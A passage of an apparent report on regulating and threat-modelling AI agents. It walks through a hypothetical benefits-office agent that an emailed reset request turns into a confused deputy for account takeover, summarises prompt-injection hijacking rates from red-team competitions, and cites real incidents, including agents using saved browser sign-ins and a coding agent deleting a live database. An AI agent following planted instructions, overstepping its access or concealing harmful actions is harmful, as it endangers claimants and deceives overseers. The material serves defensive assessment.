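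Two other initiatives are less directly useful to an institution buying an agent. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for developers, though they "may also apply to deployers" of highly capable agents. One practice is to verify containment after an incident before letting the agent resume work. NIST also launched a programme in July that tests models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but a model's score does not show what the model could do with the permissions a hospital gives it.

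US agencies must follow a binding process for approving systems, but they do not yet have a finished set of AI-agent controls to use in it. NIST intends its overlays to be optional in any case, so organisations can adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they find useful.

### Critical infrastructure

In December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and partner agencies in several countries published joint principles on AI in operational technology (OT). The agencies advise operators to understand AI's particular risks, consider whether using it in OT is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. The principles are voluntary and cover agents as well as simpler forms of AI.

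They say operators should almost certainly not use language models to make safety decisions in OT. They also recommend sending data out of the control network for analysis, so that the AI does not need a permanent connection back in. For example, a water utility could let an agent study exported pump readings and suggest maintenance, while an engineer decides whether to change a setting.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its high-risk category for critical infrastructure is narrow. It covers AI intended as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that shuts down an overheating transformer would probably qualify, but one that patches the electricity company's office laptops would not. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, exclude components used only for cybersecurity.

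An agent that runs the equipment day to day is harder to classify. The recitals describe safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, which seems to exclude the agent. However, the Act's definition includes components whose failure would endanger people or property, and the agent seems to meet it. A recital cannot override an article, so an operator should not rely on the exclusion.

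The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, design it for human oversight and assess its conformity before sale. The operator must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess how most high-risk systems they use affect fundamental rights, but the Act exempts critical-infrastructure systems from this requirement.

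These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for this class.

NIS2, the EU's cyber security directive, applies through national laws to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and water, and to central government. They must manage the risks to all the network and information systems they use, with measures that include access control, supply-chain security and checks on whether those measures work. Senior management must approve the measures and can be held liable if the organisation breaks these rules. Organisations must send the authorities an early warning of any significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72.

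NIS2 covers the agent that patches office laptops because the agent can change systems the company relies on, so the directive needs no special test for agents and has none. A European utility that looked only at the AI Act might wrongly conclude that it had no duty to assess that agent.

### What financial supervisors expect

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has addressed agents most directly. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions that explicitly cover agents. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI, rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it, and apply controls in proportion to the risk. The board and senior management would be responsible for oversight. MAS guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when assessing the firm's risk.

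In the US, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that AI agents may act without human validation, exceed the authority a user intended, or reach results through steps that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms monitor what agents access, track their actions, and decide where a person must intervene. The report creates no new obligations, but an older FINRA rule already requires firms to maintain a reasonable system for supervising their business, whichever tools they use.

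The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) has a binding information security standard, CPS 234, for banks, insurers and pension funds. A firm must classify its information assets by criticality and sensitivity, protect them accordingly, test the controls and notify APRA of a material security incident within 72 hours. The standard does not mention agents, but its approach suits them well. An agent that can write to the payments ledger needs controls strong enough to protect the ledger, even if its task is minor.

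Financial firms in the EU follow a separate regulation, DORA, in place of NIS2's main security duties.

### Singapore's framework and rules for government departments

Singapore also has a general framework for agents, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. It is voluntary, and any organisation can use it. Before deployment, an organisation considers how much error the task can tolerate, what data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can write as well as read, and whether its actions can be undone. It then limits the agent's tools and autonomy, names the people responsible, and sets points where a person must approve an action. These factors cover access and autonomy more fully than the American high-impact test, so a US agency could reasonably borrow them for a network agent that falls outside M-25-21.

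The UK, much like the US, has separate rules for its departments' algorithmic tools and for the security of their systems. Central departments must publish a record of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. This requirement would usually not apply to a network agent. Under GovAssure, departments assess their critical systems against a cyber security framework and undergo independent review. An agent with administrative access to one of those systems belongs in that assessment. The government's AI Playbook, which is guidance, adds that departments should have meaningful human control at the right stages.

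Australia revised its policy on AI in government in December 2025. Agencies must name an owner for each AI use within the policy's scope, keep a register and, as the requirements phase in, complete an impact assessment. A use can come into scope if it materially influences administrative decisions or could cause more than insignificant harm. The second criterion could cover a network agent even if it doesn't influence administrative decisions. Australian government systems also need a security authorisation before they operate.

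### Can an official delegate a power to an agent?

An agent can have every technical permission it needs to cancel a pension even if nobody has the legal authority to let it do so. Legislatures give powers to ministers, agencies or named officials, who can usually delegate them only as far as the law allows. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent was authorised to act, but not under what legal authority. They promote their own system for registering agents as the solution, but an institution has to deal with the problem whether or not it accepts their proposal.

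Some statutes authorise decisions by computer. In the UK, the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Several Australian statutes treat a computer's decision as the decision of the official who arranged for its use. Legislators wrote these provisions with fixed-rule programs in mind. The word "computer" probably covers an AI agent, but it is harder to say that an officer is responsible for the operation of software that chooses its own steps and may choose different ones next time.

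Without such a provision, the law is much less certain. UK courts have long accepted that civil servants may exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name, but that principle assumes a person for whom the minister answers to Parliament. A US federal appeals court held in 2004 that an agency is presumed able to delegate to its own subordinates, but may delegate to outsiders only if Congress has authorised it. An AI agent is neither a subordinate nor an outsider, but if a vendor controls the model and can change it, a challenger could argue that the agency has handed part of its judgement to an outsider.

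In the Australian case of *Pintarich* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on a tax debt. The majority held that there was no decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The dissenting judge thought the law should adapt to automation. On the majority's view, a person could rely on an AI agent's letter and later learn that it had no legal effect.

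Lack of authority does not free the institution from responsibility. In a Canadian case that Blycha and colleagues cite, a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha and colleagues argue that a deployer cannot use an agent's unpredictability as a defence in negligence, because reports of agents exceeding their instructions have made that kind of harm foreseeable.

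Most network administration, such as patching a server, does not exercise a statutory power. In that work the agent is a tool, and the agency is responsible for it as for any other software. But some technical actions also determine a person's legal position, as when locking an account suspends a payment. An assessor can review the agent's privileges and mark those whose use would exercise a legal power. Unless a statute clearly allows automation, an official should make those decisions and examine the evidence closely enough to reach their own judgement.

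| Instrument | Whom it binds | Trigger | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-25-21 | US executive agencies | AI output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects | Testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring |
| Authorization to Operate | US federal agencies | Any federal information system | Security testing and signed risk acceptance |
| NIST agent overlays | Nobody; optional | Use of agents | Still in preparation |
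| Joint OT principles | Nobody; voluntary | AI in operational technology | Review of need, risk and safety; testing |
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure class | Providers and operators, from 2 December 2027 | AI as a safety component | Provider's conformity assessment; operator's monitoring |
| NIS2 | Larger organisations in listed sectors; central government | Any network or information system they use | Risk analysis and checks on security measures |
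| MAS proposed guidelines | Singapore financial institutions; not law | Any use of AI | Inventory and rating of each use |
| FINRA supervision rule | US brokerage firms | Any regulated business | Reasonable supervisory system |
| APRA CPS 234 | Australian banks, insurers, pension funds | Any information asset | Classification and control testing |
| Singapore agentic framework | Nobody; voluntary | Deployment of an agent | Review of access, autonomy and reversibility |
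| UK GovAssure | Central departments | Critical systems | Cyber assessment with independent review |
| Australian government AI policy | Federal agencies | Influence on decisions, or potential harm | AI impact assessment |

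## Threat modelling: tracing what an agent could reach and do

Most of the rules above require an institution to assess an agent's risks but do not prescribe a method. Threat modelling, which means working out what could go wrong and by which path, is a natural starting point because an institution can do it on paper, before buying anything. ASD's ACSC also advises developers to base their test scenarios on the resulting threat model.

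A hypothetical benefits office uses an AI agent to answer email from the public. The agent reads each message, looks up the sender's case record and replies. Staff who forget their passwords write to the same mailbox, often from private addresses because they cannot open their work email. The help desk therefore gave the agent a tool that resets staff accounts and emails a temporary password to whoever asked. Nobody approves individual replies or resets.

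### Components, privileges and inputs

The analyst starts by listing the components and the data that flows between them. Here the components are the public mailbox, the scaffolding, the model on the vendor's servers, the case database, the reset tool, the outgoing mail server and a memory where the agent keeps notes on earlier correspondence. Messages and case details flow to the model, and replies and temporary passwords leave by email. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) suggests cataloguing the tools and resources the agent can use in each phase of its working loop. It draws on code and configuration files as well as documentation, which may not cover tools added later.

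Next comes a list of every privilege, with what it allows in practice.

| Privilege on paper | What it allows in practice |
|---|---|
| Read the public mailbox | Read every message in it, including claimants' medical letters |
| Look up case records | Read all 40,000 records, because the agent uses an account made for caseworkers |
| Send replies | Send any text to any address |
| Reset staff accounts | Set a new password on any of 300 accounts, because the tool runs under the help desk's account |

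The agent inherited its access to all the records and accounts. Inherited privileges are easy to overlook because nobody grants them to the agent by name. In September 2026 the Australian government began investigating how an OpenAI agent had accessed government health portals. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the incident offline and tested agents based on five current models in the reconstruction. In 14 of 15 runs, the agents entered a restricted area using a sign-in saved in the browser. An analyst who listed only deliberately granted privileges would have missed that sign-in.

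The list should also record what further access each privilege could give the agent. For example, the benefits agent cannot approve a payment, but it can reset the account of a supervisor who can.

The analyst then marks which inputs outsiders can write to. These include the public mailbox and the case database. Claimants wrote much of the database, including the free-text answers on their forms and the letters they uploaded, although it looks internal. The agent's memory also counts, because its notes are based on what outsiders sent. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text entered the model's long-term memory and affected its answers weeks later. Only the office's standing instructions and the reset tool's responses contain no text from outsiders.

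### The worst path

To trace paths from those inputs to harmful actions, the analyst assumes that the model may follow any instruction it reads. This is pessimistic, but it is consistent with David C's argument that models do not separate instructions from data. It also spares the analyst from having to predict the model's behaviour. The only question is whether the permissions and connections allow the path. In the benefits office, the worst one runs as follows:

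1. An attacker writes to the public mailbox from a private address, claims to be a payments supervisor who is locked out, and asks for a reset.
2. The agent calls the reset tool. The tool checks the agent's credential, which is valid, and sets a new password on the supervisor's account.
3. The agent emails the temporary password to the attacker.
4. The attacker signs in as the supervisor, changes the bank details on a batch of claims and approves the payments.

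This is a confused deputy problem, and the attacker needs only a plain request, not a prompt injection. The analyst should not count a standing instruction to verify staff first as a barrier, because the attacker can try to get around it with an injection. A second sign-in step, such as a code sent to the supervisor's phone, would count if the reset does not clear it.

The blast radius is everything the supervisor's account can reach. If the attacker picks an administrator's account instead, the blast radius could be most of the network. A useful estimate of the harm covers how many people it would affect, whether the office could undo it and how long it would take to notice. In this case, the logs would show a supervisor approving payments as usual, so some claimants might miss their rent before anyone found out.

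### Removing the reset tool and tracing again

The office removes the reset tool, and staff go back to phoning the help desk. This closes the takeover path, no matter how persuasive the email is. Because another path is now the worst, the analyst traces the remaining inputs again.

An outside attacker could write to the office and get the agent to fetch another person's case record. The agent can read all 40,000 records and write to any address, so it could then send the record to the attacker. This would not let anyone redirect a payment, but the office cannot take back a record once it has been sent, and the record might contain the new address of a claimant hiding from a violent partner.

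The office could use ordinary code to ensure replies go only to the address on file for the case. An attacker who asks about a stranger would then only cause the office to write to the stranger. But an attacker who is also a claimant could still have the stranger's details sent to their own address. The code therefore also has to restrict each message to the one case record whose address will receive the reply. The memory needs the same restriction, or notes about one claimant could end up in a letter to another.

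A smaller risk remains despite all of this, because an outsider can pose as a claimant and get the agent to send that claimant an official message containing a fraudulent link. The harm is limited to the people the attacker can name, and the office can reduce it by using fixed templates or having a clerk check replies. Whether a clerk's check is worth the delay depends on the kind of action and on how well people review an agent's work.

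Removing one privilege closed the most damaging path with few drawbacks, but some risk of disclosure remained even after three restrictions. An assessor who stopped after tracing the first path would have approved an agent that could send any person's record to any recipient.

### When to repeat the analysis

A threat model goes out of date as easily as an approval does, so the office should decide in advance which changes require a new analysis. Clear cases are a new tool, a wider permission, a new model and a new source of text.

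Changes to other systems can matter as much as changes to the agent. If the office starts letting claimants edit their address online, the rule that replies go only to the address on file becomes weaker, because someone who steals a claimant's login can change the address first. A review that looks only at the agent's settings would miss this. To catch it, the threat model has to list the facts that each control depends on, and the owner of each system has to know that the agent relies on it.

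### Attack catalogues

The trace above depended on the analyst thinking of each attack. Catalogues of known attacks help with that. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released a list of ten risks for agents in December 2025, and OWASP (2025) reports that more than 100 experts contributed. The ten entries are:

- goal hijack, where planted text redirects the agent
- tool misuse, where the agent uses a permitted tool harmfully
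- identity and privilege abuse, where the agent acts with authority it should not have
- supply chain vulnerabilities, where an outside component is malicious or compromised
- unexpected code execution, where the agent writes or runs harmful code
- memory and context poisoning, where planted information affects later tasks
- insecure communication between agents, where someone forges or alters messages
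- cascading failures, where one error spreads through connected agents
- exploitation of human trust, where a convincing explanation leads a person to approve something harmful
- rogue agents, where an agent departs from its purpose

Announcing the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) insist that the ten risks are not theoretical, and they name a case for six of them. Their example of goal hijack is EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies EchoLeak as demonstrated rather than realised, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

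MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a more detailed catalogue called ATLAS. It sorts attacks on AI systems into tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques for achieving them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists several techniques specific to agents, such as taking credentials from an agent's configuration, finding out which tools it has, and sending data out through a tool call. In *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), the consultancy Thoughtworks recommends the catalogue as a shared vocabulary. It found that teams without one often overlook risks or treat them as a formality.

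Arranging techniques in sequence can also show where one control would block several attacks. MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. In the benefits office, outgoing email is a chokepoint because both the temporary password and the stranger's record leave through it. Restricting the recipients would have blocked the takeover and the disclosure. But an attacker could still have used the reset tool to lock out all 300 staff, so removing that tool was worthwhile.

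Catalogues are weaker on harm that involves no attacker. ATLAS covers adversaries by design, and OWASP's list also focuses mostly on them. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of the 72 incidents of real-world harm they studied. In those cases the agent was doing its assigned task and ran into an ordinary hazard, such as a test database shared with the live site. Kumar and colleagues count 92 failures without an adversary among the 487 records in their registry.

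Their registry shows that OWASP's categories are broad, since all 451 records within the list's scope fit at least one. But a category can fit an incident without pointing to the right remedy. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a company's live database, and Sotiropoulos files the case under rogue agents. Wang and colleagues recreated the incident with a test suite that used the live database. Current models wiped the data in about half of the runs, but in none of the 15 control runs where the tests used a temporary database. The experiment cannot establish what happened inside Replit's agent, but it suggests that an assessor who read "rogue agent" and bought monitoring software would have missed the cheaper fix of separating the test database from the live one.

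### Starting from capabilities

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) start with what the agent can do, whereas a catalogue starts with attacks. Their paper, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, presents the Agentic Risk and Capability framework. They wrote it for GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, partly because they think security-style threat modelling is too complex for many developers.

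An organisation using the framework first describes the agent's components (model, instructions, tools and memory), the design of the whole system, and its capabilities, such as running code, making transactions or managing computer systems. It then considers three kinds of failure for each element: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. The organisation records each plausible combination of element and failure in a risk register, with the harm it could cause and a set of controls. The register covers accidents as well as attacks, so for the benefits office it would include both an attacker's reset request and a mistake in which the agent resets the wrong person's account.

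Staff then rate each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and drop those below a threshold. Khoo and colleagues illustrate this with two invented agents. The first is a research agent that searches the web. Of the 38 risks that apply to it, 10 remain with thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and these require 17 controls. The second, a coding agent, has more capabilities and a stricter threshold, and 25 of its 48 risks remain.

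The filter saves work, but it can discard a catastrophic risk because it is unlikely. If the benefits office rated the takeover 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, the research agent's thresholds would remove it from the list. An analyst working on paper also knows least about likelihood. An office using this framework should probably keep every risk with the highest impact rating, whatever its likelihood.

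A second weakness is that the register ties each risk to one element. Khoo and colleagues mention risks from the interaction of several capabilities only among those that remain after controls are applied. In the benefits office, reading public email and resetting staff passwords are each harmless alone, but the worst path exists because one agent does both. A capability register is a good way to check that the list of privileges is complete, but somebody still has to trace the paths between them.

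### Why an average can hide the main risk

Large institutions may have hundreds of agents and need to decide which ones to examine closely. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers a way to do this by scoring each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, action authority, blast radius, reversibility and data sensitivity. The scores put the agent in one of three tiers, and higher tiers require stricter controls. Khoo and colleagues also abbreviate their framework to ARC, so an assessor should check which one a vendor means.

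Averaging the twelve scores would be misleading because safety on one dimension does not make up for danger on another. The benefits agent's power to reset an administrator's account is just as dangerous even though the agent serves only one office. An agent with eleven 1s and one 3 averages about 1.17, the same as an agent with ten 1s and two 2s, which has no serious weakness. A wider scale would hardly help, since eleven 1s and a 5 average only 1.33.

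Liu and colleagues therefore use a "critical dimension" rule, under which a single score of 3 puts the agent in the highest tier. Their example decision-support agent averages 1.42, below the 1.5 boundary between low and medium risk, but is still in the highest tier because it handles regulated data. They keep the average to separate low from medium risk, but it has no effect under their published rules, because any score of 2 already makes an agent at least medium risk and the average cannot reach 1.5 without a score of 2 or more. In effect, the tier is the highest single score, adjusted for the agent's level of autonomy.

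The result depends heavily on who fills in the form, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their own examples, they describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments but score them 1 for action authority, which their rubric defines as read-only or advisory. A score of 3, for full authority to execute transactions, would have moved these agents from medium to high risk.

Tiers also cannot show whether a change has helped. The benefits agent scores 3 for data sensitivity because it handles claimants' records, so it stays in the top tier whether or not it has the reset tool, and even after the office has restricted the replies. An institution can use tiers to decide which agents need a threat model, but they are a poor substitute for one.

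### STPA and failures where every part works

Traditional safety methods such as fault trees trace an accident back to a part that failed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation and other high-risk industries, also covers accidents in which every part worked as designed. ASD's ACSC recommends STPA for agents, along with a security extension called STPA-Sec.

The analyst first identifies the losses that the people affected would find unacceptable and the system states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls what, including the commands that go down and the feedback that comes back up. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon, and then works out how each of these could happen.

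In the benefits office, a claimant asks why their payments have stopped. The record includes a caseworker's note that the claimant's former partner reported them for undeclared income. The agent answers accurately and names the former partner. There is no attacker, the agent opened the right record, and the reply went to the right address, so the restrictions from the earlier trace do not prevent the disclosure. An analyst who starts from the loss "an informant comes to harm" is more likely to find this risk than one who starts from outsiders' inputs. The lookup tool can prevent the disclosure by leaving caseworkers' notes out of what it passes to the model.

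*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example. A calendar agent moves a work meeting that clashes with its user's medical appointment, and its email to the user's coworkers reveals what the appointment is for. Doshi and colleagues identify possible losses by asking what each affected person values, turn those losses into requirements, and rewrite the requirements as rules that software outside the agent can enforce. One such rule is that no email may contain event details private to someone other than the recipient.

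Doshi and colleagues checked the rules on a mathematical model of the agent and its tools. Without the rules, the checking program quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data. After the rules were added, it found none among all sequences up to a set length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This result is stronger than a reviewer's opinion, but it applies to the model rather than a running agent, and it depends on private data being labelled correctly. They recommend the approach for agents with narrow tasks, since it is hard to state precise requirements for an agent that can do almost anything.

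STPA also covers the people around the agent. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied it and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. They found that a valid control can fail because it comes too late, for example when monitoring lags well behind the agent's actions. In AI companies' published policies, they also found a named role that could expand an agent's deployment but no matching role that could cut it back. The benefits office could easily have the same gap, because the help desk added the reset tool on its own initiative and it may not be clear who has the authority to remove it.

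The method takes judgement and time. Carlucci and colleagues kept their diagrams at a high level because full ones would have been too dense to use. They also expect different analysts to identify different hazards from the same material. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which still let others inspect an analyst's judgements.

### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

So far the benefits office has controlled everything except the vendor's model. That changes if its agent starts exchanging messages with other organisations' agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, wrote a framework for this situation for the Australian government. It has three tiers, based on the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

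- Singular governance: one organisation controls every agent.
- Federated governance: several organisations accept shared rules but each runs its own agents.
- Open environments: agents meet with no common authority.

Reid and colleagues trace each problem from a risk factor (a condition that makes failure more likely) to a failure and then to its consequence. Prevention controls act before the failure, and recovery controls limit the damage afterwards. They also identify who can apply each control.

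Suppose the benefits agent asks a bank's agent to confirm that an account belongs to a claimant. The risk factor is that the office cannot inspect the bank's agent. The failure is that the benefits agent accepts a wrong confirmation, and the consequence is a payment to the wrong person. The office and the bank can prevent some errors by agreeing on a fixed message format, but neither can impose it alone. The office can hold the first payment to any new account for a few days without the bank's agreement. If the bank refuses to change anything, that delay may be the office's only control, and the office must judge whether it is enough.

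An office may be in the open tier without planning to be. Reid and colleagues treat the tier as a result of an organisation's own deployment decisions, but they also report that consumers' agents are beginning to use customer-facing services. A claimant's personal agent can write to the public mailbox as easily as the claimant can. No contract covers that exchange, so the benefits agent should treat the personal agent's messages as it would any stranger's.

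The framework leaves out failures of single agents, so an institution with one agent gets little from it until that agent starts interacting with other agents. It offers a selection of controls without prescribing any. It is also partly based on consultations with firms, where deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026.

### What paper analysis leaves out, and whether anyone has tested it

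A threat model can show that a path exists, but not how often anyone will take it. The takeover path might succeed on the first attempt or the thousandth, depending on the model, the wording of the email and how many attackers try. Controlled tests can measure some of this, but incident collections cannot supply the rest, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against reading their registry as a failure rate.

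A threat model covers only what its analysts think of, and they can easily miss a harmful combination of tools. Unlike a filter for one particular attack, removing a privilege gives some protection against these omissions, because it also blocks uses of that privilege that nobody foresaw.

Researchers have done some testing of older threat modelling methods. The best known is STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, such as impersonation and tampering, that analysts apply to each component and data flow. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) reviews studies that measured how many of the threats analysts listed were correct, how many real threats they found and how fast they worked. In an industrial study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a team using STRIDE documented 27 threats and a team using a variant meant to produce fewer documented 13. On review, 12 of the first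 team's threats and all 13 of the second team's were correct. The first team's other 15 lacked enough information to judge. With only one team per method, the study cannot show which method is better, but it is a good reason not to judge a threat model by how many threats it lists.

Researchers have only just begun to compare threat-modelling methods for agents. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) studies a protocol that lets agents make payments. It compares a catalogue of 48 threats, built with a method designed for agents, with the output of an AI tool that applies STRIDE. The tool fully or partly covered 32 of the 48. This shows that two reasonable methods can produce noticeably different lists, but it doesn't prove that STRIDE overlooks real dangers, because a language model judged the matches and the researchers built the catalogue themselves.

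None of the methods for agents described here comes with evidence that institutions using it have fewer incidents. Khoo and colleagues leave empirical validation to future work, and Liu and colleagues call their example scores illustrative. The best support for the basic idea is indirect. Across the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, agents repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, and in at most 1% once the researchers removed the cause given in the report. Removing the right hazard clearly works, but Wang and colleagues knew which one to remove because the accident had already happened, while a threat modeller has to find it beforehand. Since analysts differ in what they notice, an easy precaution is to have two people trace the same agent separately and compare their lists before anyone approves the agent.

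## Controlled tests of agents

Controlled tests can measure some of the rates that a threat model cannot supply. Researchers give an agent a task in a simulated workplace and record what it does. In some tests an attacker tries to take over the agent, and in others the researchers watch for harm the agent causes on its own. Most of the published figures come from government institutes and the companies that build the models. Nearly all of these figures describe a model in someone else's setup, so an institution can use them to set expectations but still needs to run its own trial.

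### How often outsiders hijack an agent

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, uses "hijacking" to mean prompt injection that gets an agent to take harmful actions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reports CAISI's first results, from tests using AgentDojo, a free test suite from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, a chat service and banking. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and encounters data containing an attack. The suite's strongest attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models.

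CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to write new attacks tailored to this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, so an attack could not score well just by fitting the tasks used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker does not need to know an office's setup in detail.

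Both measurements used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 11% rate was measured with attacks that were already public, which are much easier to resist than attacks from someone who studies the model and adapts. The model is long out of date, but the gap between the two rates is a reason to check who wrote the attacks behind any hijacking rate and when they wrote them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger test, a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with sponsorship from AISI and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. Some agents used tools such as email or payment systems, some wrote code, and some operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. An attack usually counted as successful only if the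 agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message to the user.

Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts, and worked at least once against every model. Hijacking rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a working attack on Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and on Opus in 13. More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its hijacking rate was weak and not statistically significant, and how the developer trained the model seemed to matter more.

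Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A real attacker would have to find that out or guess. For some institutions, though, the rates are too low. The concealment rule excluded many cases in which an agent did the harm and then mentioned it, and disclosure afterwards is little help if the action was an irreversible payment. With or without concealment, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, almost twice its headline rate, and the most robust models did so in 1% to 3%.

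The competition is now held regularly, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a newer model, lists further rounds up to August 2026. Developers now use attacks from these rounds as a benchmark, and the results have improved quickly. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document OpenAI published with the model in September, estimates an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July was 2.0% after 15 attempts, and no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The two companies may have used different sets of attacks, so these figures do not show which model is safer.

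This is real progress, but against attacks that people had already found. OpenAI's benchmark consisted of 1,810 attacks collected by April 2026, and Gray Swan gives developers the attacks that worked on their own models. The 2026 figures are therefore more comparable to CAISI's 11% than to its 81%. Nobody has published an equivalent of the 81% figure for the newest models discussed here, and an assessor should expect it to be higher than the published figures.

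The setting also makes a large difference. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. The coding result would therefore have been of very little use to an office whose agent clicks through web pages.

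### Why a rate per attempt misleads

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred, so a hijacking rate of 1% is riskier than it sounds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

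| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Attack success rates in the competition ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, a seventeenfold difference, but an attacker who kept trying would probably break even the model with the lowest rate. Keeping the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 1% would require a success rate of about one in 100,000 per attempt.

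Real attempts are rarely independent, so the calculation can overstate or understate the risk. It overstates the risk if some attacks never work, however often the attacker repeats them. Suppose that half of the messages an attacker might write always fail and the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who picks one message at random and sends it 100 times has only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, because half of the time the chosen message can never work. An attacker who writes a new message for each attempt still has a 63% chance.

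In CAISI's repeated tests of five harmful actions, the average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. If each action had had a 57% chance every time, success would have been practically certain after 25 attempts. The average rose less than that because some actions were much harder to trigger than others. The results for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface were similar. Its rate rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% after 200, whereas independent attempts with a 17.8% chance each would have reached 78.6% after about eight.

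The defender can also interrupt the series of attempts. A mail filter that blocks a sender after three suspicious messages makes the fourth attempt harder, if someone notices the first three.

The calculation is too optimistic if the attacker learns which attacks work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had worked once on a Claude or GPT model in the competition, they worked again at least half of the time. Someone who finds one good attack can therefore raise their success rate from around 1% to 50% or more. The attack may also work on other models. The 44 attacks in their benchmark that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on weak models seldom worked on strong ones.

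An agency that counts on noticing a series of failed attempts may not see any, because an attacker can buy access to the same model the agency uses, fail 500 times in private and send only the message that worked. If many agencies use that model, the same email may work on several of them in one afternoon, so the risks to those agencies are not independent.

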